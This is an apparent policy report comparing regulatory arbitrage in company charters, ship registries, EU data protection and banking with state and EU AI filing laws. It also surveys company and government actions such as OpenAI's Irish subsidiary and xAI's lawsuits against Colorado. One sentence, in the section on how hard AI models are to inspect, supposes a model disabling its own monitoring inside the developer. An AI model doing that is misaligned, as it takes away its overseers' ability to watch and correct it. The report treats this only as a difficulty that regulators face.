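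A developer's threat to leave can also work when leaving would make no financial sense. New York can look up a listed company's revenue, but it probably doesn't know how much profit the company makes from New York customers, so a developer that would lose $480 million by leaving can still threaten to go. A legislature that made even a rough estimate of that loss would be less likely to give in.

The payoff table assumes that a strict state enforces its law. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model this choice with three groups: users who decide whether to trust AI, developers who decide whether to follow the rules, and regulators who decide whether to enforce them. Members of each group tend to copy whatever earns others in the group more. In the basic version, a regulator's payoff from enforcing, compared with not enforcing, is

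−*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*

where *c* is the cost of enforcement, *x* the share of users who trust AI, *y* the share of developers who comply, and *v* the regulator's cost of punishing a violator. The result is always negative, so regulators stop enforcing the rules no matter how severe the penalties are for developers.

Rewarding regulators for catching violators helps only partly. In some of the simulations, enforcement rises until developers comply. Regulators then have nobody to catch, so they stop paying for enforcement, and unsafe development returns. Enforcement lasts longer if users trust AI only when the regulator has a good record and the regulator's funding depends on people using AI. But this worked only when enforcement was cheap, succeeding at a cost of 0.5 units against funding of 4 and failing at a cost of 5.

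Real regulators don't simply copy whichever colleague earns most, and New York's office recovers its costs regardless of how many people trust AI. Still, a state with a strict law could enforce it weakly, looking strict to voters while reassuring developers in private. Its neighbours might take years to notice. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model omits relocation and competition between groups of countries. They suggest treating each group as an island, with developers moving between islands and regulators copying the more successful ones.

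The harm that moving would do to a developer's reputation is also hard to estimate, because it depends on whether users check the regulator's record. A hospital buying an AI system might prefer a developer that answers to a strict authority. If so, a developer that left that authority would lose sales well beyond one state. But most chatbot users probably don't know which office receives the developer's incident reports, in which case moving would do almost no harm to its reputation unless newspapers covered it.

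Developers also do not always decide by adding up costs. An owner's dislike of a state's politics can matter too, and the relocation condition does not include it. In July 2024 Elon Musk said he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and the social network X from California to Texas, and gave a California law about schools and pupils' gender identity as his final reason.

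## What happened when other registries competed

In the two-state game, governments weaken their rules when they expect firms to move away. Firms are most likely to move when they can change their legal home cheaply and keep their customers. American companies have had that choice since the nineteenth century, and shipowners since the 1920s. International banks and companies covered by EU data protection law have a more limited version of it.

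### Company charters

A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. That state's law then governs its "internal affairs", mainly relations between its managers and shareholders, and the other states accept this. To move, a company usually merges into a subsidiary set up in the new state. The merger requires a board recommendation and a majority shareholder vote. Apart from changing which state's law governs the company's internal affairs, the move has no major consequences, according to the law professor Marcel Kahan's review of the research, *The State of State Competition for Incorporations Revisited* (2023).

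More than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, have Delaware charters, according to the Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report*. The division brought in $2.05 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $2,000 for each of the state's roughly one million residents. In New York the same sum would be about $100 per resident, which is one reason small states are more likely than large ones to compete for charters.

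Most companies stay in Delaware for its law and courts rather than to save money. Investors know the law well, and a specialist court decides business disputes quickly and without juries. The state's annual tax on corporations runs from $175 to $200,000, or $250,000 for the largest filers, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Corporate Franchise Taxes* (2026). The example developer, which has a Delaware charter, could therefore save at most $250,000 a year by moving that charter elsewhere, or about 0.001 percent of its revenue.

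In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, accused Delaware of leading a race to the bottom. He examined decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court and found them too favourable to managers. He argued that because managers control where a company incorporates, a state that wants incorporation fees will favour them at the shareholders' expense.

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company governed by a bad law. Raising money would then cost the company more, and a rival could buy it cheaply and replace the managers. States would therefore do best by offering the law that made companies most valuable. Roberta Romano supported Winter's view in 1985 with evidence from companies that had moved their registration to another state.

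Several later studies generally found that share prices rose by around 1 percent when companies announced that they would reincorporate, a gain of $100 million for the shareholders of a $10 billion company. This fits Winter's view, but shareholders have to approve these moves, so the studies mostly cover moves that shareholders liked. They can't include cases in which managers kept a company in a state whose law protected their jobs.

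Robert Daines compared companies by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies had a higher ratio than similar companies elsewhere, but a follow-up by Guhan Subramanian found no statistically significant difference after 1996. Kahan points out that even a large Delaware advantage would not prove a race to the top. If other states were competing, they would have copied whatever made Delaware companies more valuable, and the advantage would have disappeared.

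The most useful test for a regulator compares a state that competes for companies with others that don't. Brian Cheffins, Steven Bank and Harwell Wells used three indexes to score shareholders' rights since 1899 under Delaware law, Illinois law and a model act that many states adopt. Two indexes declined modestly and the third was mixed, but the pattern was similar under Delaware law, Illinois law and the model act. Since Illinois and the drafters of the model act hardly competed for companies, something other than competition may have caused the decline.

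### Why few states compete and few companies move

In *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law*, Kahan and Kamar (2002) argued that Delaware was the only state making a serious effort to attract public companies. Most other states earned little from an extra incorporation because they charged either a low flat tax or a tax on business done in the state, which companies owed wherever they had incorporated. None had built a court to match Delaware's. In most states, doing so would take a constitutional amendment and provoke opposition from trial lawyers.

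Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani agreed that other states weren't competing, but thought those states saw no point in competing because Delaware would copy any improvement. Nevada's experience suggests that a state can still win part of the market. It raised its maximum annual tax from $85 to $11,100 in 2003, and it attracts 6 to 7 percent of the companies that incorporate outside their home state. According to Michal Barzuza's research, Nevada appeals to companies that want extremely lax law.

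Companies also seldom move, even though moving costs little. Ofer Eldar and Lorenzo Magnolfi counted 607 reincorporations by public companies between 1995 and 2013, or about 32 a year among several thousand companies. Many founders never compare the states' laws. Robert Anderson found that the choice of law firm was one of the most important influences on where a private company incorporated, because national firms tend to recommend Delaware and local firms tend to recommend their own state.

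Delaware also attracts companies because so many are already incorporated there. Lawyers and investors know its law, and each new case makes the outcome of later disputes easier to predict. Sarath Sanga estimated that these network benefits account for most of the growth in Delaware's market share after a series of legal changes in 1985 and 1986. Such benefits would do little to keep companies at an AI register, because a confidential risk summary is no more useful to a developer when its competitors file at the same office.

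### Delaware's response to recent departures

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down a pay package for Elon Musk worth about $56 billion. Tesla's shareholders voted in June to move the company's charter to Texas. Delaware's legislature then amended the state's corporate law. *State Competition*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, calls the amendments the most sweeping in fifty years.

The law, SB 21, took effect in March 2025. It protects certain deals between a company and its managers or controlling shareholder from lawsuits if independent directors or the other shareholders have approved them. It also limits which internal records shareholders can demand before suing. Both changes make it harder for shareholders to challenge the people who run a company, though the Delaware Division of Corporations describes them as balanced.

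Texas was competing too. It opened a specialist business court in September 2024, and in May 2025 it let listed companies set a minimum shareholding, of up to 3 percent, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. In a company worth $1 trillion, a 3 percent stake is worth $30 billion. Kahan and Kamar's 2002 account of a lack of competition between states no longer fits Texas, although they attributed that lack partly to politics and thought it could change.

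Delaware's figures since then point in different directions:

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Fortune 500 companies | 67.6 percent | 66.7 percent | Over two-thirds |
| Share of US companies going public | About 93 percent | 81.4 percent | Nearly 70 percent |
| New corporations formed | – | 58,313 | 74,716 |

The 2020 figures come from the Delaware Division of Corporations, and the two 2024 percentages come from its *2024 Annual Report*. Established companies have hardly moved, but the share of newly public companies choosing Delaware has fallen sharply. Part of the fall may reflect a change in the kinds of company going public. The fall also fits the idea that a firm is easiest to attract before it has settled anywhere.

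According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), Delaware's secretary of state told a state panel that SB 21 and marketing had helped settle anxiety about the state. The growth in new corporations is consistent with that, but most new corporations are small private companies with little reason to care about lawsuits over controlling shareholders. *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues from history that an exodus was less likely than the law's supporters claimed. If so, Delaware weakened shareholders' rights in order to prevent departures that mostly would not have happened.

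The charter debate leaves out most of the people an AI law is meant to protect. Winter's argument depends on investors, who can pay less for a company's shares if they dislike the law of the state where it incorporates. People harmed by the company's products have no similar influence over that choice. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) notes that there is virtually no research on whether the choice of state makes companies more likely to break other laws. So even convincing evidence of a race to the top for shareholders would not show that competition over AI incident reports would work as well for the public.

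### Ships

A merchant ship sails under the flag of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety standards and its crew's working conditions. An open registry accepts ships from foreign owners with little or no connection to the country. For example, a Greek owner can register a tanker in Liberia, hire a crew from the Philippines and carry oil to Rotterdam. The owner usually saves on tax and wages, and can change flags by filing paperwork and paying a fee, without changing the ship's route or customers.

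Shipowners have used this freedom far more than companies have used theirs. At the start of 2026, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together registered about 45 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The ten largest open registries hold 55 percent, according to *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL. Greek owners control 5,124 ships, but only 562 fly the Greek flag, the newspaper To Vima reported.

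In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France bore the damage, although it had not registered the ship. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports. Asian and Pacific authorities signed a similar agreement in Tokyo in 1993.

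Inspectors board a ship, check its certificates and look at its equipment and living quarters. If they find serious faults, they can hold the ship in port until the owner fixes them. They apply international safety rules even to ships registered in countries that never accepted those rules, so an owner can't avoid the rules by registering there. The authorities also share their results, so an inspector in Antwerp can see what a colleague found in Lisbon.

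The Paris authorities use those results to rank flags on a white, grey or black list, based on three years of inspections. They treat a 7 percent detention rate as normal and allow for chance. For a flag with *N* inspections, the two limits are

0.07*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.07 × 0.93))

With 100 inspections, the limits are about 2.3 and 11.7 detentions, so a flag with two or fewer goes on the white list and one with 12 or more goes on the black list. With 30 inspections, the lower limit is below zero, so a flag can't get on the white list even if it has no detentions.

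A flag's place on the lists affects how often inspectors examine a ship and when they can ban it. They normally examine ships they consider low-risk every two to three years and high-risk ships about every six months. If they detain a ship under a black-list flag more than twice in three years, they can ban it from the region's ports for at least three months. Owners who trade with Europe therefore have a reason to avoid the most careless registries, and registries that want their business have a reason to turn away bad ships.

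Liberia, the largest open registry, is now on the white lists of both Paris and Tokyo, according to the trade newspaper Lloyd's List. It is hard to say how much port inspections contributed, because insurers and stricter tanker design rules also raised standards. Inspections have not stopped the competition over cost. Greece is also on both white lists, but its registry shrank by 4.4 percent in a year, New Republic Liberia reported in *Liberia strengthens top flag position while Singapore leapfrogs Hong Kong*.

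Port inspections have much less effect on ships that avoid the ports where they take place. Tankers carrying oil in breach of sanctions have moved to small registries. World Ports' *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* links a surge in such flag-hopping to growing sanctions and tighter rules. Changing to another genuine flag may be arbitrage. Some of these tankers, however, sail under the flags of registries that do not exist, which is noncompliance.

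### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, lets a company deal mainly with one national authority for its activities across the Union. This lead authority is in the country of the company's main establishment, normally its central administration in the EU. That office must decide how the company uses personal data and have the power to carry out those decisions, so a postal address isn't enough. Otherwise, the company has to deal with each country's authority separately.

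Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI all have their main EU establishments in Ireland. Low corporate tax, the English language and an existing technology industry attracted companies there, so their presence doesn't prove they wanted a lenient privacy regulator. But it made Ireland's Data Protection Commission responsible for the privacy of hundreds of millions of people who live elsewhere, while the jobs and tax revenue stayed in Ireland.

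The GDPR limits this advantage by giving the other authorities a say in cross-border cases. The lead authority must send them a draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, where they are all represented, settles the dispute by a two-thirds majority. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the board's ruling.

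An inquiry into WhatsApp, which Meta owns, tested this procedure. The Irish commission opened it in December 2018 to examine whether the company had told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). Eight other authorities objected. The commission could not reach agreement with them and referred the dispute to the board on 3 June 2021, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022).

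The European Data Protection Board issued *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021) on 28 July. The board found further violations and ruled that the fine should reflect all the violations together, whereas the Irish draft had counted only the most serious. It also told the commission to consider the whole group's revenue in setting the fine, and cut WhatsApp's time to comply from six months to three. The commission then fined WhatsApp €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

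As in the WhatsApp case, the Irish commission fined Meta more than it had proposed in two other cases, following rulings by the board. In January 2023 it fined Meta €390 million over advertising on Facebook and Instagram, after proposing at most €59 million. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States, although its draft had contained no fine. These disputes went the furthest, so they exaggerate how far Ireland differs from the other authorities in ordinary cases.

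The board was better at correcting lenient decisions than slow ones. The other authorities could raise a formal objection only once Ireland had produced a draft, which took two years in the WhatsApp case, so a company that wanted more time could still benefit from a slow lead authority. The EU has since adopted deadlines for these investigations, starting in 2027.

Court cases add further delay. WhatsApp challenged the board's ruling, but the EU's General Court refused to hear the case. In February 2026, the higher court overturned that refusal and sent the case back for a decision on its merits, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026). Four and a half years after the fine, no court had decided whether the board was right. WhatsApp had called the board an "unelected authority" and wanted it to answer to the courts, The Irish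 Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026) reported.

### Banks

A bank that dislikes its home country's rules can lend more abroad or open a subsidiary there. The subsidiary is a separate company with a local licence and its own capital, and it mainly follows the host country's rules. Setting one up takes much more work than changing a ship's flag, but the parent bank keeps its home customers.

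Houston, Lin and Ma (2011), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, tested whether banks move money towards lighter regulation. They used data on what banks from 26 countries had lent to or invested in 120 countries from 1996 to 2007, and combined it with three worldwide surveys of banking rules. For each pair of countries, they measured the yearly growth in the banks' claims (loans and other investments). In simplified form, they estimated

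growth = *a* × home rules + *b* × host rules + institutions + other controls

The controls included income, population, distance, a shared language, lasting differences between countries, and events that affected every country in a given year. If banks were escaping strict rules, *a* should be positive and *b* negative. The economists found this pattern in about 14,000 observations.

Claims on the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than claims on the country with the most. The average growth rate was 2.89 percent. If claims on the most restrictive country grew at that average rate, $100 billion would become about $133 billion in ten years, while the same amount of claims on the least restrictive country would become about $165 billion.

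Other rules had similar effects. Bank capital rules that were stricter by one standard deviation, a typical difference, raised the growth of money leaving a home country by 1.05 percentage points and lowered the growth of money entering a host country by 0.77 points. Stronger supervisors and stricter disclosure rules were also associated with more money leaving and less arriving.

Banks wanted fewer restrictions, but they also wanted courts that would make borrowers repay. A typical difference in creditors' legal rights raised the growth of incoming money by about 6 percentage points, more than any of these differences in regulation. Light regulation attracted much more money to host countries with strong property rights and good information about borrowers.

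Houston and colleagues then looked at where 301 large banks had set up abroad. Banks from strictly regulated countries were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with lighter rules. Opening a subsidiary is closer to choosing a regulator than lending abroad is, because a subsidiary comes under the host country's rules, while loans from head office often remain subject to the home country's.

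Cause and effect are hard to separate. A government might relax its rules because foreign money is arriving, or as part of a wider reform that attracts banks for other reasons. The economists tried to address this by predicting each country's regulation from factors such as latitude and ethnic diversity, which they assumed did not affect bank lending directly. That assumption is questionable, since both factors are related to a country's wider economic development. The overall pattern is convincing, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

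Moving to a country with weaker rules isn't always harmful, either. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, Taboada (2015) describes research with Andrew Karolyi on banks that bought foreign banks. Buyers tended to come from countries with stricter regulation than the countries where they bought banks, and investors reacted better when the buyer's home rules were stricter. One explanation is that a buyer brings stricter supervision with it. But share prices don't measure the risk to taxpayers, who may have to rescue a bank that fails.

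Banking regulators have tried to close gaps in supervision between countries. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International had charters in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran much of its business from London, so no authority supervised the whole group. Regulators closed it in July 1991 after discovering enormous fraud. The next year an international committee of bank supervisors agreed that one home authority should oversee each international bank as a whole. If that authority couldn't do so adequately, a host country could restrict the bank or keep it out.

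### Which features AI filings share

These systems differ in whether other places accept a firm's registration, how much it costs to move, and whether officials where the firm does business can check on it. The table compares these systems with the AI laws of New York, California and Illinois.

| System | Do other places accept one registration? | Cost of moving | Can officials at the place of use check? |
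|---|---|---|---|
| Company charters | Yes, in every US state | Low | Hardly, since they apply the home state's law |
| Ships | Yes, in nearly every port | Low | Yes, by boarding the ship |
| EU data protection | Mostly, through the lead authority | Moderate, since the office must take real decisions | Yes, by objecting to a draft decision |
| Banks | Partly, since a subsidiary needs a local licence | High | Yes, for subsidiaries |
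| State AI filings | No | Very high, since the developer gives up customers | Partly, since they can test a model on sale but not see its training |

The first column shows where the AI laws differ most from company charters and ship registration. Because New York and Illinois do not accept each other's registrations, a race like the one among ship registries is unlikely under the present laws, at least for developers that sell in these states. If the states did accept each other's registrations, AI registers would resemble ship registries more than company charters, because developers would have no familiar body of law or specialist court to keep them from moving.

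AI models are harder to check than ships. An inspector can see a corroded hull even if the flag state has certified the ship as sound. An official in New York can test a model that is on sale, but the tests won't show how much computation went into training it or whether it ever disabled its monitoring inside the company. To find that out, the official needs the developer's records or another authority's help. If only the developer's staff use a model, officials have nothing to examine, just as port inspectors can't examine a tanker that never enters their port.

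Regulators also could not copy the white and black lists, because there are too few large developers. If five developers each had two inspections a year, a register containing all of them would have 30 inspections after three years, too few to qualify for the white list even with a perfect record. An AI authority would have to examine each developer individually instead of relying on statistics about each register. This is manageable for five companies, though it would be impractical for the world's 116,000 merchant ships.

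## What AI companies and governments have done so far

No AI developer is publicly known to have moved its headquarters, training or sales to escape a filing duty. Companies have mostly complied with AI rules while lobbying to change them. Some have kept products out of Europe or sued. An Italian regulator later lost its case against OpenAI because the company had chosen Ireland for its European subsidiary. Governments have made more concessions. In 2026 New York and Colorado rewrote AI laws that had not yet taken effect, and a similar bill failed in Utah.

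### Who signed the EU code

A company that signs the EU's voluntary code of practice can prove that it complies with the AI Act by following the code. A company that doesn't sign has to prove this some other way, with less certainty about what will satisfy the AI Office. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The safety and security chapter, which contains the deadlines for reporting incidents, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

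About 26 companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by the day before the AI Act's duties began to apply, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, a decision that Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) covered when the company announced it. It must find another way to show that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. For incident reporting, though, its partial signature is as good as a full one.

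Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," Euronews (2025) reported. Meta still has to notify the Commission of its largest models and report serious incidents, but it has not accepted the code's fixed deadlines.

Meta moved nothing and the same law applies to it, so this isn't regulatory arbitrage. Signing doesn't prove that a company welcomes the rules, since it would owe most of the same duties without signing.

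### Models kept out of Europe

Between June 2018 and May 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed or withheld 11 percent of their language model releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the US. These figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, for which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, studied 375 releases. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in the UK. For example, according to the trade publication ActuIA, Meta suspended the European launch of its multimodal Llama 3 models, which handle more than text.

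Europeans rarely had to wait for the most capable model, and people in the UK never did. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, though software developers there could build on it as soon as American developers could.

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Nine cases had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

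The attributions are uncertain because they rest on public sources, and a company that isn't ready to launch has a reason to blame regulators. ActuIA, for instance, attributed Meta's decision on Llama 3 to a combination of data protection, competition and AI law. The AI Act's duties also applied only during the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could still create barriers, according to Figueiredo (2026), a reporter for the news service MLex.

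The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, but companies held back more models in the EU. GovAI suggests this was because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. Delays became rarer over time, possibly because regulators had clarified the rules, and there were none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Companies may therefore hold back fewer products from a jurisdiction with a filing regime if its authority publishes clear guidance before the duties begin.

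Companies have released some models only to selected customers, regardless of country. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to chosen technology and cybersecurity companies. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the European Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without obtaining access, although Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. OpenAI did offer the Commission access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5 Cyber.

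Anthropic's restriction was a security measure, and nothing suggests the company was trying to avoid a filing. The restriction still left European officials knowing little about a model that could affect their own computer networks. US export controls later led Anthropic to withdraw models from foreign users as well, and GovAI thinks American security policy may now limit European access more than regulation does.

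### OpenAI's Irish subsidiary

ChatGPT had a data breach on 20 March 2023. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary four days later, and on 30 March the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, temporarily barred the company from processing Italians' personal data. Because the subsidiary came first, it can't have been a response to the ban, and OpenAI had the same business reasons as other technology companies to choose Ireland.

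The Garante opened formal proceedings in January 2024. On 15 February, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment, which made Ireland the lead authority for its data protection cases. In November, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for violations that included training its models without an adequate legal basis. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

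In March 2026, Rome's ordinary court annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). EU data protection law does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company acquires an EU establishment, so the court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, the case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already reached a final decision. The Garante issued its decision almost nine months after Ireland's authority had taken the lead role.

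The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations completed before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the material on continuing ones. It noted that the board's opinion "mainly" concerned continuing violations, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only".

Lawyers disagree about what will happen to the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take it up, and describes the choice of a European base as "a strategic lever for risk management." *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can act. Ireland's authority comes from the subsidiary, and the completed violations happened before Ireland had recognised that subsidiary. If the article is right, no regulator can punish those violations.

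The same article gives a hypothetical example involving DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment. About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek separately. If it obtained recognition for a European office a month before one of those authorities issued a fine, the Rome court's reasoning would defeat that fine and every other pending one. A company could then wait to see whether an investigation was going badly before choosing its regulator. Lawmakers could prevent this by keeping each case with the authority that was responsible on the date of the violation or the date the case opened.

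OpenAI gained more from this arrangement than any developer is known to have gained by moving a training site, and it kept its Italian customers. But Ireland has not always been lenient. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how the Irish regulator persuaded Meta in 2024 to pause training on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year. The regulator also took X to court over using posts to train Grok, xAI's chatbot, and X agreed to stop.

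Italy's temporary ban had more effect than its fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way for users to keep their data out of training, and an age check.

A developer of general-purpose models could not choose a different regulator for its notices and incident reports under the AI Act by moving its office within the Union, because the AI Office supervises these models in every member state.

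### xAI's lawsuits and Colorado's new law

Colorado's 2024 AI act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. It would have required companies to prevent discrimination, assess their systems' impact and make detailed disclosures to the state attorney general, but it was not a frontier reporting law like New York's. After delays, it was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

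xAI sued on 9 April. It argued that the act would force it to change Grok's answers to suit the state's views, in breach of its right to free speech. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists three further claims: that the act burdened interstate commerce, that key parts were too vague, and that it denied companies equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, also on equal protection grounds.

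Three days later a judge suspended enforcement. Both sides had asked for the delay, and the judge did not rule on whether the act was constitutional, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

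The new act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, removes the annual impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. It mainly requires companies to tell people when AI has contributed to a decision about them.

xAI was probably less influential than the sequence suggests. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original act. According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), five other leading Colorado Democrats had pressed the legislature to delay it, including Phil Weiser, the attorney general whom xAI later sued. A working group that Polis convened published a plan for a narrower act on 17 March, more than three weeks before the lawsuit. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* notes that the replacement reflects the group's recommendations.

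The lawsuit may still have affected the timing. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes how Colorado's legislators failed to agree on changes in two regular sessions and a special one. They then passed the replacement in about a week. The article attributes the effort partly to pressure from the Trump administration. The state's politicians, xAI and the federal government all wanted a weaker law, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

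The case was still open in October, when Colorado was preparing a public hearing on rules for the new act, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Under the agreement that suspended the old act, xAI has 28 days after the state adopts those rules to ask the court for an injunction.

xAI has also sued California over a law on disclosing training data. A court refused to block that law while the case continued, and xAI appealed. It then challenged a Minnesota law against apps that make fake nude images, and the judge asked why the company had waited three months if the matter was urgent, as the title of Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) puts it.

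Suing makes financial sense for a company in xAI's position. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists the company as incorporated in Nevada with its headquarters in California, so it had no base in Colorado to move. To leave the state, it would have had to give up customers there. A lawsuit costs a few million dollars at most in its early stages, and if it succeeds, the company keeps those customers and no longer has to follow the rule.

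### Warnings that rules will drive AI abroad

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI Act. OpenAI had opened its Irish subsidiary two months earlier. OpenAI stayed in the EU and later signed all three chapters of the code of practice.

In March 2025, OpenAI instead warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030," and Google made a similar point about global competition. On this view, strict rules do harm even if no American developer moves, because they slow American companies down and the leading models then come from China.

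Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes both companies and argues against giving up safety rules to win a race. Abiri first objects that a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that abandons its rules to move a few months faster gets only a brief advantage.

A supporter of OpenAI's position could use the same figures to argue that even a small delay would let China overtake. But the state filing duties do not delay launches, so the warning about China is a much weaker argument against them than against licensing.

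Abiri also argues that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. This is less convincing as a general claim, because large, rich markets attract investment and also tend to pass more laws, so regulation may not be what attracts the money. Abiri gives better support by citing a review of research on environmental rules, which found generally small effects on competitiveness. However, most of that research concerns manufacturing, and a software company can reorganise more easily than a steelworks.

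The danger Abiri describes resembles the two-state game, with countries in place of states. Each country removes safeguards hoping to get ahead, and all end up less safe. Abiri and OpenAI disagree mainly about what a country gains by removing safeguards first.

### New York and Utah

Governor Hochul had already agreed with legislators to rewrite New York's act when she signed it in December 2025. In her signing memorandum, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The amendments adopted California's definitions but left New York with a registration duty and an assessment, neither of which California has.

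A state trying to win developers from California would hardly have imposed either one. The rewrite looks more like an attempt to give companies one set of definitions. It may also have been meant to guard against legal challenges under President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws. Lobbying could have contributed to either motive.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed HB 286, a bill that resembled California's law. It used the same 10^26 threshold and $500 million revenue test, and would have given developers 15 days to report safety incidents to a state office. It would also have required large developers to publish safety plans, along with separate plans to protect children who use popular chatbots, and would have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

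The bill passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The bill failed without any developer having to threaten to leave. Competition with a neighbouring state can't explain the pressure that Utah's legislators faced from a president of their own party. Hostility among local voters doesn't seem to explain the failure either. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent, though primary voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

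The federal government has so far put pressure on the states without a national law, although Congress has bills on the subject. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement.

### Governments trying to attract developers

The EU AI Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies test AI systems under official supervision before selling them. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) notes that governments set these up early partly to attract AI businesses. She predicts that if national authorities interpret the Act differently, companies may choose the most convenient authority, a practice she calls "sandbox arbitrage".

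This is a prediction based on the countries' preparations as of June 2025, and no one has yet documented such a case. Studies cited by Ahern found that investment in financial start-ups tended to rise after a country introduced a sandbox, which supports the prediction indirectly but doesn't show companies moving from one sandbox to another.

Officials can't relax the Act's rules for companies in an AI sandbox, and a company that finishes the testing gets no legal presumption that its system complies. Sandboxes mainly serve makers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. A frontier developer could not use one to avoid notifying the Commission of a large model.

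In 2026, after the US government had restricted foreign access to new American models, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, urged the Commission to consider bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the EU. He proposed to offer legal certainty, access to the European market and capital, but not lighter rules, and suggested that a company so concerned with safety would do better in Europe. The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* judged the proposed move unrealistic.

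### Whether companies change rules more than they leave

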